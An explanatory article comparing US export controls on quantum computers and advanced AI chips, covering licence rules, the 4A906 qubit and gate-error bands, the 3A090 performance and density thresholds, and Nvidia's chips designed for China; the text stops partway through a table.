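# Export controls on quantum technology and on AI chips compared

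## What is controlled and how an export licence requirement works

Export controls require companies, universities and individuals to get a government's permission before they send certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. Governments apply them to weapons and to "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the dual-use rules, called the Export Administration Regulations. Its authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

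Two of the newer parts of those regulations concern computing. Since October 2022 BIS has required licences for exports of the most powerful AI chips to China, acting largely without other governments. Since September 2024 it has also required licences for quantum computers above a certain size and accuracy, alongside several allies that adopted nearly the same text. Both controls depend on technical measurements, such as how many operations a chip performs each second or how often a quantum computer makes an error. As machines improve, a limit that covered only the most advanced products when officials wrote it may later cover ordinary ones, or miss new designs that get the same result another way.

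### From a technical description to a licence decision

US export controls on quantum computers and AI chips use the Commerce Control List, a catalogue of technical descriptions. An exporter compares its product with these descriptions, and if the product matches one, it gets that entry's code, called an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). Quantum computers with enough qubits and low enough error rates fall under 4A906, and AI chips above set performance levels fall under 3A090.

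BIS's *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024), the rule that created the quantum entries, includes a key to these codes. The first digit gives the category, with 3 for electronics and 4 for computers. The letter gives the kind of item: A for equipment and components, B for test and production equipment, C for materials, D for software and E for technology, which in export law means the know-how for developing, making or using something. The last three digits give the reason for the control. Numbers from 000 to 099 stand for national security, and 900 to 979 for "plurilateral" controls, which several governments adopt in matching form without agreement in a formal international body. The AI chip entry's number falls in the national security range, but BIS imposed the control to protect "regional stability", because of the risk that exports will destabilise a part of the world.

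Whether a product with a code needs a licence depends on where it is going. US regulations sort countries into groups, including A:1 for close partners, D:1 for countries of national security concern, and D:5 for countries under a US arms embargo. China is in both D:1 and D:5. For a 4A906 quantum computer, the destination makes no difference at this stage, because BIS requires a licence for every country, allies included. For a 3A090 chip, the destination matters a great deal. BIS first aimed the requirement at China. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) extended it to other countries on the US lists of concern, and to any buyer headquartered, or with an ultimate parent headquartered, in Macau or a D:5 country. A Chinese firm's subsidiary in Frankfurt therefore counts as a Chinese buyer. BIS repeated this in guidance of 31 May 2026, according to the law-firm note *BIS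 Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

Some exports that would otherwise need a licence can go ahead without an application under standing exemptions from BIS, called licence exceptions. The main one for quantum technology is License Exception IEC (Implemented Export Controls), which lets exporters ship quantum items to countries whose governments have adopted equivalent controls. BIS keeps a table of which countries qualify for which items. The only other exceptions for these items are a few narrow ones, such as those for government use and replacement parts.

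If no exception applies, the exporter applies for a licence, and officials judge the application under a review policy set by the regulations. Under a presumption of approval, BIS grants the licence unless it finds a reason not to. Under a presumption of denial, BIS refuses the licence unless the applicant can overcome the presumption. Case-by-case review starts with neither presumption. For quantum items, BIS presumes approval for A:1 countries and denial for D:1 and D:5 countries. It reviews other applications case by case, considering whether the export would add to the military potential of a D:1 or D:5 country or destabilise the region.

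BIS requires a licence to export a quantum computer classified under 4A906 to any country, but exempts exports to countries on the IEC table. A licence for an A:1 country that has not adopted the controls will probably be granted, while one for China will probably be denied. The licence requirement for 3A090 chips doesn't cover most close allies in the first place, unless the buyer has a Chinese parent or rents computing power to Chinese companies on a large scale. Until January 2026, BIS presumed denial for any such chip going to China. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), it now reviews applications case by case for chips below certain limits, including Nvidia's H200, if the exporter meets a list of conditions.

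### Re-exports, deemed exports, listed buyers and foreign-made goods

BIS's current definition of an export, *§ 734.13 Export*, covers shipments out of the United States, electronic transmission, and the release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country. Lawyers call this last kind a deemed export. If a laboratory in Boston shows controlled design data to a Chinese engineer on its staff, the law treats this as an export to China. The rule does not cover US citizens, permanent residents or people with protected status, according to BIS's guidance page *Deemed Exports*.

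The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) defines a re-export as the shipment of an item under US jurisdiction from one foreign country to another. If a European dealer lawfully buys a server full of controlled chips and later sells it to a customer in China, the dealer needs a US licence for the second sale. From 2009, BIS held that supplying computing capacity over a network, for example by renting out time on the server, was not subject to its rules, but it narrowed that position in November 2026. The law firm Wiley traces the position in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

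The Entity List restricts sales by buyer rather than by product. Exporters need a licence to send items to the organisations BIS names on it, in many cases including items that other buyers in the same country can receive without one. BIS added four Chinese organisations in 2015, for example, because US officials tied them to supercomputers that they believed were used in work on nuclear explosives. A listed company can try to buy through a subsidiary with another name, so in September 2025 BIS issued *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities*, which extended the restrictions to any firm at least 50 per cent owned by listed entities. It suspended the rule within two months, during trade negotiations with China, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). The suspension now runs to 10 January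 2027, according to *New Rules Snag Affiliates of Sanctioned Entities in Export Web*, a page by the regulation tracker PolicyRisk.

Under the foreign direct product rule, the United States claims authority over certain goods made entirely abroad. BIS's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* (2011) covers goods that are the direct product of specified technology or software, or that come from a plant whose major equipment is itself such a product. The rule matters most for chips, because the leading factories are outside the United States and depend on American tools and design software.

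### Qubits, gates and errors

An ordinary computer stores information in bits, each 0 or 1, while a quantum computer stores it in qubits. A qubit is a physical system with two states, such as an atom with two chosen energy levels or a small superconducting circuit, and it can also hold a blend of the two, called a superposition. Measuring it gives 0 or 1, with probabilities that depend on the blend. Describing several qubits together takes one number for every possible string of 0s and 1s, so each added qubit doubles the count, and 30 qubits take about a billion numbers. A quantum program acts on all these numbers together so that wrong answers cancel and the final measurement probably gives a right one. Researchers know how to do this only for certain kinds of problem.

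The steps of such a program are gates. A two-qubit gate makes what happens to one qubit depend on the state of another. The standard one, the controlled-NOT or C-NOT, flips the second qubit only if the first is 1. Every gate has some chance of failing, and the chances compound. If each gate fails once in a thousand times, a program of 1,000 gates runs without error about 37 per cent of the time, and a program of 10,000 gates about once in 22,000 attempts.

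Error correction lets a quantum computer work with unreliable qubits. The simplest scheme stores a 0 as 000 and a 1 as 111, then repeatedly checks whether neighbouring qubits agree. The checks don't reveal the stored value, but a single flipped qubit shows up as a disagreement, which the machine can correct. The scheme fails if at least two of the three qubits flip, which happens only about 0.03 per cent of the time if each flips with a probability of 1 per cent. Practical schemes must also correct a second type of error that has no counterpart in ordinary computers, and they use many physical qubits for each protected, or "logical", qubit. The checks themselves use two-qubit gates, which can also fail, so correction helps only if the gates' error rate is below a certain threshold. Below that threshold, larger codes suppress errors exponentially. This is why BIS considers C-NOT error as well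 as the number of physical qubits.

Governments worry most about code-breaking. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found a quantum method for factoring whole numbers and computing discrete logarithms that is vastly faster than any known method for ordinary computers. Much internet encryption is secure only because those two problems are hard. In *Assessing the Benefits and Risks of Quantum Computers*, Scholten, Williams and colleagues (2024) called the danger provable and substantial. They also judged that the machines of February 2024 posed no such risk, that code-breaking programs were too large to run without error correction, and that useful applications would probably come first. Most of these researchers worked for companies that build or sell quantum technology, but that does not affect the argument about program size.

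A second concern is simulation. Molecules and materials obey quantum mechanics, and the resources an ordinary computer needs to model them exactly grow exponentially with the size of the system. A quantum computer would avoid this exponential growth. Better models could help companies develop drugs and batteries, and could also help military researchers develop explosives, fuels or heat-resistant coatings.

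When BIS imposed the quantum controls, it wrote that near-term machines at its threshold would show a "high level of technological sophistication" that warranted control. It did not mention code-breaking. In the press release, *Department of Commerce Implements Controls on Quantum Computing and Other Advanced Technologies* (2024), officials referred more broadly to technologies with military applications and to threats to national security in the wrong hands. The quantum threshold therefore measures how advanced a machine is and has no direct link to any harm it could do. This choice is defensible because dangerous machines will be developed from harmless ones, and a control imposed only once they existed would come too late. But it also means nobody can check the threshold against a particular harm to see whether it is in the right place.

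### AI chips, training and inference

An AI chip is a processor that performs many simple multiplications and additions at once. The neural networks behind current AI systems are essentially very large tables of numbers called weights, and running a network means multiplying its inputs by those weights. Developers set the weights by training. They feed the network examples, measure how far its output is from the desired one, adjust every weight slightly and repeat, often for weeks on thousands of linked chips. Inference is the use of the finished model, as when someone types a question and the chips compute a reply. Training benefits from fast arithmetic and fast links between chips. Inference is often limited by memory, because the chip has to read the weights again for each piece of the reply. A chip can therefore be mediocre for one job and good for the other, so any ranking on a single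 scale is doubtful.

Training a large AI model takes many chips, so a chip's value to an army or a company depends on how many the buyer can put together. BIS therefore has reason to consider the number of chips exported as well as the performance of each one. One condition in its January 2026 rule is that a product's total shipments to China and Macau be no more than half of what US customers have received.

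BIS was far more specific about the dangers of AI chips than about those of quantum computers. BIS (2022) wrote in its October 2022 rule that China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, planning and logistics, to run autonomous systems for electronic warfare and signals intelligence, to design and test nuclear and hypersonic weapons, and to monitor its own citizens. It added that China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which joins civilian industry to the armed forces, made it difficult to tell which items were for restricted uses. A year later BIS put more weight on AI models, arguing that models trained on advanced chips can improve the design and use of weapons and surveillance systems.

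BIS's reasoning had shifted again by January 2026. In the rule that opened case-by-case review for H200-class chips, BIS cited the national security benefits of American leadership in AI and required exporters to certify that sales to China would not delay orders from US customers. The rule replaced a presumption of denial, although neither the chips' design nor the military uses BIS had described had changed.

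### Dates

The chip controls began on 7 October 2022, when BIS created 3A090 and required licences for China under a presumption of denial. In October 2023 it rewrote the entry, adding more countries and the headquarters test, effective 17 November. The quantum controls followed on 6 September 2024, in a package of 18 new list entries that also covered some chip-making and metal-printing technology. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for chips, but in May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. The softer review policy for chips like the H200 took effect on 15 January 2026. On 19 November 2026, BIS required licences for chips bound for data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The same rule extended the licence requirement to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and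 Thailand, and formally removed most of the Diffusion Rule (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). BIS (2026) said the November rule was meant to stop buyers from getting round the existing chip controls through remote computing in third countries, and it now calls the chips "super intelligence (SI)" chips.

### Why the quantum controls pass for multilateral

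The 2024 quantum controls were not multilateral in the export-law sense when BIS issued them, although people often describe them that way. In export law, a multilateral control is one that the members of a formal body have agreed on. For dual-use computing that body is the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose 42 member countries, including Russia, decide by consensus. BIS stated in the 2024 rule that the relevant multilateral regime did not control these items, and that US law required the government to seek their addition to the regime's list.

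The confusion comes from the rule's wording. BIS began with the principle, from the 2018 Act, that multilateral export controls are the most effective, and then presented the new entries as consistent with those of several international partners. A reader could easily conclude that the new controls were themselves multilateral. Later in the rule, BIS explained that it was also controlling the items "unilaterally" for regional stability, a ground it does not normally add when a regime has agreed a control unanimously. It placed the quantum entries in the 900 series under the heading "Plurilateral", which is accurate because each government chose to adopt the controls in its own law and can change them without asking the others.

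## The quantum threshold: number of qubits and gate error

A quantum computer falls under 4A906 if it has at least 34 physical qubits and its C-NOT error is low enough for a machine of its size. The limit on errors gets looser as machines get bigger, and from 2,000 qubits it disappears. BIS wrote the entry as eight bands:

| Physical qubits | Under 4A906 if the C-NOT error is | One failed gate in about |
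|---|---|---|
| 34 to 99 | 0.0001 or lower | 10,000 |
| 100 to 199 | 0.001 or lower | 1,000 |
| 200 to 349 | 0.002 or lower | 500 |
| 350 to 499 | 0.003 or lower | 333 |
| 500 to 699 | 0.004 or lower | 250 |
| 700 to 1,099 | 0.005 or lower | 200 |
| 1,100 to 1,999 | 0.006 or lower | 167 |
| 2,000 or more | any value | no limit |

A machine with 33 qubits is outside the entry, however low its gate error. Its exporter may still need a licence, for example if the buyer is on the Entity List.

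The bands also apply to hardware that is not a complete computer. Two other paragraphs of 4A906 cover the chips and circuits that hold the qubits, and the equipment that calibrates, sets, manipulates and measures them, if this hardware is specially designed for a computer in one of the eight bands. Control electronics designed for a 50-qubit machine with an error of 0.002 are therefore outside 4A906, while similar electronics for a 250-qubit machine with the same error fall under it. Separate entries cover the refrigerators and purified materials that some quantum computers need.

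The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a correction to the rule on 27 December 2024, fixing wrong cross-references and paragraph numbers, as well as errors in the entries for metal printers and for silicon and germanium compounds. It did not change the 4A906 table. The summary of BIS's November 2026 rule on remote computing, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, lists changes for AI chips but none for quantum computers.

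### Which qubits count

BIS counts only physical qubits that are "fully controlled", "connected" and "working", and it defines each of these terms in notes to the entry.

Logical qubits, which are error-corrected, do not count toward the threshold. BIS gave no reason for excluding them, but a good practical one is that their number depends on which error-correcting code the operator runs, and the operator can change the code. *Export Controls as Innovation Marketing?* (Nguyen 2025), a law journal article, puts the current ratio at 30 to 10,000 physical qubits per logical qubit. But Quantinuum, which builds trapped-ion computers, reported 48 logical qubits on its 98-qubit Helios machine in 2025. A stronger code that uses more physical qubits per logical qubit would make only one from the same 98. The physical count is the same either way, so an exporter can state it once. The drawback is that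 a better code makes a machine more powerful without changing its classification, and better codes are one reason estimates of the qubits needed to break encryption have fallen.

"Fully controlled" means that the operator can calibrate the qubit, set its starting state, apply gates to it and read it out, as necessary. "Working" means that the qubit performs universal quantum computation to the accuracy in the system's specifications. Universal quantum computation uses a set of gates sufficient for any quantum program. Large chips often have a few defective qubits, which are not counted.

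Because the maker writes the specifications, it might try to sell a 105-qubit chip as a 99-qubit one by declaring six qubits out of use. BIS did not address this case directly, but it explained that a computer "supporting" a number of qubits is one capable of confining, controlling, measuring and processing the information in them. Under that wording, qubits that the maker has merely switched off in software probably still count.

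"Connected" means that the machine can perform a two-qubit gate between any pair of its working qubits. BIS added that this doesn't require all-to-all connectivity. A machine can bring distant qubits together in steps. On most superconducting chips, a qubit can interact only with its neighbours on a grid, so the program swaps its state from one neighbour to the next until the state is beside the qubit it needs to interact with. Each swap takes three C-NOT gates.

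This indirect route adds errors that the C-NOT error doesn't reflect, because BIS defines it as the average for nearest neighbours. On a machine with a C-NOT error of 0.003, a gate between two qubits ten steps apart on a grid takes nine swaps and a final C-NOT. That makes 28 C-NOTs, and at least one of them fails about 8 per cent of the time. BIS gives the same rating to a trapped-ion machine with the same C-NOT error that can move any two ions next to each other, though it needs only one C-NOT, which fails 0.3 per cent of the time.

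The word "connected" also limits how an exporter adds up qubits on separate chips. If two 60-qubit chips share a cabinet but have no quantum link between them, no gate can act on qubits from both chips, so on a plain reading they are two 60-qubit machines. A link that carries quantum states between the chips makes them one 120-qubit machine. BIS lists such links among the components it controls.

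BIS did not say how to measure the average error. Engineers can test one pair of qubits at a time or all pairs at once, and the second method usually gives a worse figure because neighbouring gates disturb each other. Many machines also build a C-NOT from another two-qubit gate and some single-qubit gates instead of performing it directly. A difference of a few parts in ten thousand in the measured error rarely matters, but it could decide the classification of a machine close to its limit.

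The entry covers two ways of computing. In the circuit model, the more familiar of the two, a program is a sequence of gates. In one-way computing, the machine first links many qubits in a shared quantum state and then computes by measuring them, usually choosing later measurements based on earlier results.

The entry does not cover quantum annealers of any size. An annealer starts in the lowest-energy state of a simple system and slowly changes the system until its lowest-energy state represents the answer to a problem. It has no C-NOT gates, so the error measure does not apply to it. The exclusion covers the Advantage2, an annealer with more than 4,400 qubits that the Canadian company D-Wave launched in 2025. If BIS counted qubits alone, the Advantage2 would be far into the top band.

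Qubits are hard to count in quantum computers that use light, because these machines generate photons during the computation and discard them afterwards. A machine may therefore contain no qubits when it is shipped. BIS noted this and said such machines can still fall under 4A906, but it did not say whether to count the photons a machine handles at one moment or all those it uses over a whole program.

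### Why BIS joined two measures

BIS described the number of qubits as a measure of engineering. Getting to hundreds or thousands of them takes advances in the processor, control electronics and readout equipment, all of which have to work together. The C-NOT error measures the quality of the qubits. BIS argued that the two together are a better sign of progress than either alone, because a small machine with excellent gates can be easier to scale up than a large one with poor gates.

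BIS also argued that a larger machine can have a higher error rate and still support error correction or error mitigation. Error mitigation uses repeated runs and ordinary computing to estimate what a noise-free machine would have produced. BIS wrote that the tolerable error rate rises with the number of qubits and levels off at about 0.01 (one failure in a hundred) at around 2,000 qubits.

The bands are a poor measure of what a machine can do without error correction. In one layer of a program, every qubit takes part in one two-qubit gate. A 100-qubit machine at the limit of its band performs 50 gates per layer and completes the layer without an error about 95 per cent of the time. An 1,100-qubit machine at its own limit performs 550 gates and succeeds about 4 per cent of the time. The smaller machine is therefore much better for most uncorrected programs.

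The surface code, the best-studied error-correction scheme, puts qubits on a grid and repeatedly checks groups of neighbours. The code's distance, *d*, measures its strength. One logical qubit takes 2*d*² − 1 physical qubits, and a common approximation for the chance that it fails in a round of checks is 0.1 × (100*p*)^((*d*+1)/2), where *p* is the physical error rate. This puts the threshold for correction at *p* = 0.01, where 100*p* equals 1. Below the threshold, a larger code can reach a given reliability with poorer gates than a smaller one.

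Suppose an engineer wants one logical qubit that fails about once in 100,000 rounds. The formula gives these limits:

| Physical qubits in the code | Highest physical error | BIS limit at a similar size |
|---|---|---|
| 97 (*d* = 7) | 0.001 | 0.001 (from 100 qubits) |
| 337 (*d* = 13) | 0.0027 | 0.003 (from 350) |
| 721 (*d* = 19) | 0.0040 | 0.005 (from 700) |
| 1,921 (*d* = 31) | 0.0056 | 0.006 (up to 1,999) |

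BIS published no formula, and the two columns match at about 100 qubits because the target was set at one in 100,000, so the match isn't evidence of how officials drew the bands. The comparison does show that limits of this shape are reasonable if the concern is whether a machine can support error correction. It also shows why the tolerable error can approach 0.01 but never exceed it.

The last band, which has no error limit, doesn't follow from the same reasoning. A machine with 2,000 qubits and a gate error of 0.05 fails one gate in twenty, which by BIS's account is too often for error correction to work, yet 4A906 still covers it. Nguyen attributes the figure of 2,000 to the levelling-off, which explains why the bands stop there but not why the error limit disappears.

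BIS gave no reason for dropping the limit. One possible reason is that a company able to control 2,000 qubits at all has already solved the engineering problems BIS cares about. Another is that a buyer can often reduce errors after delivery, by recalibrating the machine or improving its control signals, but can't easily add a thousand qubits. Both are reasonable, though a limit of 0.01 would have been closer to what BIS wrote.

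Neither measure accounts for speed. Scholten and colleagues describe the size of a quantum program roughly as the number of qubits multiplied by the number of steps, and a machine's speed determines how long those steps take. Nguyen notes that qubits in current hardware tend to be either stable and slow or fast and short-lived. Trapped ions are among the slow ones and have some of the lowest error rates. So the 4A906 limits restrict the slowest designs most, and two machines in the same position in the table can differ greatly in how much work they do in a day.

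### At the edges of the bands

At an error of 0.0005, 4A906 covers a machine with 100 qubits but not one with 99. The hundredth qubit makes almost no practical difference, but it raises the error limit tenfold, from 0.0001 to 0.001. The 99-qubit machine would need a 4A906 licence only if its maker cut the error rate to a fifth. Similarly, at an error of 0.007, the entry covers a machine with 2,000 qubits but not one with 1,999. At the steps in between, the limit never more than doubles.

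The error limit only rises with the number of qubits, so adding qubits to a covered machine at the same error rate never takes it out of the entry. Reducing its errors doesn't either. An exporter can avoid the control, however, by keeping the number of qubits just below a threshold. A company that wants to sell abroad without 4A906 licences, and whose gates fail between once in 1,000 and once in 10,000 times, has a clear reason to offer 99 qubits.

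Software makes the missing qubit matter even less. Scholten and colleagues describe circuit knitting, a set of techniques that split a program needing many qubits into smaller ones and combine the results on an ordinary computer. This requires many more runs, so it suits programs that divide cleanly and can't generally replace a bigger machine. It may be enough, though, to run a 105-qubit program on a 99-qubit machine. Error mitigation similarly makes gate error matter less, because it improves the final estimate without changing the physical gate error, which is the figure BIS uses.

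### Where real machines fall

Several leading machines fall outside the entry, some of them narrowly, according to their published figures. Makers and research groups reported the figures below in 2025 or shortly before. The error figures are for the two-qubit gate each machine performs directly. They should be close to the C-NOT error, because the extra single-qubit gates needed to make a C-NOT fail much less often.

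Quantinuum reported an average two-qubit accuracy of 99.921 per cent for Helios when it launched in November 2025. Google's December 2024 specifications for its Willow chip list an average error of 0.33 per cent with gates running at the same time. In March 2025 a team at the University of Science and Technology of China in Hefei reported an accuracy of 99.62 per cent for its superconducting processor Zuchongzhi 3.0. IBM said in November 2025 that 57 of the 176 linked pairs on its latest Heron chip failed less than once in a thousand operations.

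| Machine | Qubits | Two-qubit error | Limit at that size | Under 4A906? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantinuum Helios | 98 | 0.0008 | 0.0001 | No |
| Google Willow | 105 | 0.0033 | 0.001 | No |
| Zuchongzhi 3.0 (China) | 105 | 0.0038 | 0.001 | No |
| IBM Heron, third revision | 156 | above 0.001 on most pairs | 0.001 | Probably not |
| D-Wave Advantage2 | over 4,400 | no gates | none | No, it is an annealer |

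Quantinuum's Helios has 98 qubits, two short of the band in which its error rate would bring it under the entry. With 100 qubits and the same error rate, Quantinuum would need a licence or an exception to ship it to any country. At its actual size, its error rate is about eight times the limit for control, although by most accounts it was one of the most capable quantum computers in the world when it came out.

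Willow and Zuchongzhi 3.0 have the same number of qubits and almost the same error rate, so they fall in the same band. If either team built a larger chip with gates of the same quality, it would meet the entry's threshold at 500 qubits. A US licence requirement has no effect on a machine that Chinese researchers build and use in Hefei. In early 2025, a Chinese laboratory was already making machines about as good as the best American superconducting chip on BIS's two measures.

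IBM's Condor, a 1,121-qubit processor from December 2023, is in the seventh band by size. Nguyen cites it as the largest processor when governments were writing the controls. It falls under the entry if its average error is 0.006 or lower, so the number of qubits alone doesn't determine whether it is controlled.

The definitions matter most in the top band. In September 2025 researchers at the California Institute of Technology reported an array of 6,100 caesium atoms held by laser light, each usable as a qubit, and earlier that year a Chinese team had arranged 2,024 atoms in a similar way. Neither array was a 2,000-qubit computer in BIS's sense. The Caltech team performed single-qubit operations across its array but no two-qubit gates, and without those the atoms aren't connected. If a laboratory adds gates between any pair of atoms in an array of that size, the machine comes under 4A906,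 however high their error rate.

Hardware is also closer to the bottom band, which covers machines with 34 to 99 qubits, than it was in 2024. In October 2025 IonQ reported a two-qubit gate accuracy of 99.99 per cent on a test system, exactly the limit for that band. That accuracy is easier to reach with a few ions than to maintain across 34.

### The number 34

Governments began publishing the bands before any of them had explained the figures. Spain adopted its controls in May 2023, and several other European countries and Canada followed in 2024 with almost the same text. According to Nguyen, the European rules came without a scientific or technical explanation of the qubit numbers or error rates. Physicists and quantum companies told reporters that the limits were baffling or pointless. DFN, Germany's national research network, complained in its notice *Export Restrictions for Quantum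 Computers* (2024) that there were no valid official justifications and that the restrictions covered machines too weak for practical use. It supposed that governments feared what today's hardware might help a buyer develop later.

Officials gave little explanation for the 34-qubit threshold. PC Gamer's *Multiple governments around the world have secretly agreed to restrict the export* reports that the British government refused, on security grounds, to give *New Scientist* its reasons. The French embassy told *New Scientist* that the controls came out of several years of negotiations under the Wassenaar Arrangement, which doesn't explain why the number is 34.

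The Dutch government's reasons were just as general. In a 2024 letter to parliament (Tweede Kamer, *Brief van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp*), the minister said that national security was the main motive and called the measures proportionate and neutral between countries. According to Nguyen, the minister wrote in the explanation attached to the Dutch rule that quantum computers "make a crucial contribution to certain advanced military applications".

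BIS gave the fullest official explanation of the threshold in September 2024, when it cited the technological sophistication of near-term machines with 34 or more qubits at the specified error rates. That is a reason to set a threshold near 34 qubits, but it doesn't explain why BIS chose 34 rather than 30 or 50, and BIS offered no data that would. Nguyen adds that BIS cited no scientific studies and named no expert bodies it had consulted.

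Ordinary computers can still simulate 34 qubits exactly, so the threshold does not mark the point at which they can no longer keep up, as is commonly guessed. The simulation has to store about 17 billion numbers of 16 bytes each, or some 275 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of a single large server. At 50 qubits it would need about 18 petabytes, far beyond any ordinary installation, so a threshold based on simulation would have been nearer to 50.

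Error correction is a better candidate explanation for the 34-qubit threshold. The smallest surface code that can correct an error uses 17 physical qubits, so a gate between two corrected qubits needs at least 34. With a physical error of 0.0001, the limit in the lowest band, the formula above gives each logical qubit a failure rate of one in 100,000 per round, the same target that fits the larger bands. This is still a conjecture from arithmetic, and BIS did not give this explanation. Other choices of code and target could justify other numbers.

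Some of the criticism was misplaced. DFN and PC Gamer both described the limit as more than 34 qubits, although the controls can cover a machine with exactly 34. PC Gamer also concluded that foreign buyers could get only very poor machines, but the lowest band applies only to machines with extremely accurate gates, and a 98-qubit computer as good as Helios is outside it. DFN's complaint about practical use is true of 2024's machines, but BIS did not claim that they were useful.

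Nguyen goes further, arguing that governments were responding to a shared picture of what quantum computers might one day do, and that the controls had little to do with the technology as it existed. Nguyen's main evidence is the 2,000-qubit figure, which no machine had reached. But only one of the eight bands starts at 2,000, and Condor was already larger than the starting point of the other seven. The comparison with the surface code also suggests that the bands have a technical basis. Nguyen is more convincing about the lack of evidence. If a government has a sensible reason for a threshold but doesn't publish it, outsiders can't tell whether the number should change when the technology does.

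BIS asked for public comments on the scope and clarity of the new entries, due by 5 November 2024, two months after the rule took effect.

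## The AI chip thresholds: speed, density and memory bandwidth

BIS has kept the numbers in the quantum entry as it first published them. It rewrote the test for AI chips a year after introducing it, and then added a further limit by letter. For each of the three versions, Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips, soon made a product for sale in China that fell just outside it.

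### October 2022: speed and links between chips

The first version of 3A090 covered only chips that met two thresholds, one for arithmetic speed and one for the rate of data exchange with other chips. BIS calculated arithmetic speed by multiplying the number of operations a chip performs per second, in trillions, by the bit length of the numbers it works on, and set the threshold at 4,800. The threshold for data exchange was 600 gigabytes per second, adding up both directions and all connections except those to working memory.

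Multiplying a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it processes allows speeds at different levels of precision to be compared. AI developers often use 8-bit or 16-bit numbers, which are less precise than the 64-bit numbers of scientific computing but quicker to process. A chip that can do 100 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers can usually do about 200 trillion on 8-bit ones. In both cases, trillions of operations per second multiplied by bit length comes to 1,600.

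Both limits lay at or just below the figures for the A100, Nvidia's main data-centre chip since 2020. The A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives 4,992 (312 × 16), and its links run at exactly 600 gigabytes per second. Its successor, the H100, was well above both limits.

Nvidia introduced the A800 in November 2022, a month after the rule, and the H800 the following spring. Both kept the computing speed of the original chips but had slower links between chips.

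| Chip | Speed × bit length | Link speed (GB/s) | Under 3A090 in 2022? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | Yes |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | No |

BIS had foreseen that a maker might sell an A100 with a software limit that the buyer could remove, so the entry covered chips "programmable" to reach the link speed. Nvidia said that no one could program the A800 past the limit.

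Slower links matter most in training. Developers split a large model across many chips, which must exchange partial results at every step and do no useful work while they wait for data. But programmers can reduce the traffic or schedule it better. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s and set aside part of each chip's processing capacity to manage communication, according to its technical report. V3 was close to the best American models of the time. The link limit required extra engineering from Chinese developers, but they still had the full speed of Nvidia's best chip.

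### October 2023: total processing performance and density

In October 2023 BIS dropped link speed from the test, which brought the A800 and H800 under the entry. Weeks before the rule's general effective date, the government told Nvidia to apply the new limits at once. BIS kept the product of speed and bit length and named it total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

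MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions, that the chip can perform per second. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. The industry counts this as two operations, hence the factor of 2.

Nvidia's data sheet for the H200, a version of the H100 with more and faster memory, lists 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second. That equals 494.75 trillion steps per second, so the chip's TPP is 2 × 494.75 × 16 = 15,832. AMD's MI325X has a TPP of 20,800 if its speed is rounded to 1,300 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or about 20,900 using the less rounded figure of 1,307 trillion.

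Notes to the entry limit a maker's choice of how to calculate TPP. If a chip's TPP varies with bit length, the highest value counts. Many chips can skip multiplications by zero, which lets makers advertise double the speed, but BIS uses the figure without skipping. It also uses the highest speed the manufacturer claims in a manual or brochure. The quantum entry has no comparable measurement instructions, which is one reason a chip exporter can classify its product more easily than the maker of a quantum computer close to the entry's error limit.

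The new second measure was performance density:

Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimetres

A chip's performance density is its total processing performance divided by the area of its dies, the pieces of silicon that hold the circuits. Only dies with non-planar transistors count, the three-dimensional kind that leading factories have used since the 2010s. The H200 has a total processing performance of 15,832 and a die area of 814 square millimetres, so its density is about 19.4. The A100 has a performance of 4,992 and a die area of 826 square millimetres, so its density is about 6.04.

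BIS added a density threshold because a buyer could otherwise get the same computing power from a larger number of small chips. If a designer cut an H200 into four equal pieces and sold them separately, each piece would have a TPP of 3,958, under the 4,800 limit, but its density would still be 19.4.

The two measures define a group that needs a licence, 3A090.a, and a lower group, 3A090.b, that can go to China if the exporter notifies BIS first:

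| Group | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 |

The A100 is again just above the main limits, at 4,992 against 4,800 and 6.04 against 5.92.

Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, a trade-law summary, describes the notification procedure, a new licence exception called Notified Advanced Computing, and an exemption for consumer chips. Under the exemption, a chip not designed or marketed for data centres falls under 3A090 only if its TPP is at least 4,800. Exporters can still use the notification procedure for chips above that threshold. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card, has a TPP of about 5,300. In December 2023 Nvidia introduced the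 RTX 4090 D for China, with a TPP of about 4,700.

The density limits make it expensive to keep a fast chip outside the entry. A data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,799 avoids both groups only if its density is under 1.6, which takes about 3,000 square millimetres of silicon. Chip factories can print at most about 858 square millimetres in one exposure, so the maker would need four large dies to reach less than a third of the TPP of one H100. Below a TPP of 2,400 the density limit rises to 3.2, and a chip just under that speed needs only about 750 square millimetres, which fits on one die. The practical limit for a single-die chip is therefore a TPP of 2,400.

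Nvidia had three chips ready for China within weeks. The H20 uses an H100-sized die with most of its arithmetic capacity disabled.

| Chip | TPP | Die area (mm²) | Density | Limit it avoids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
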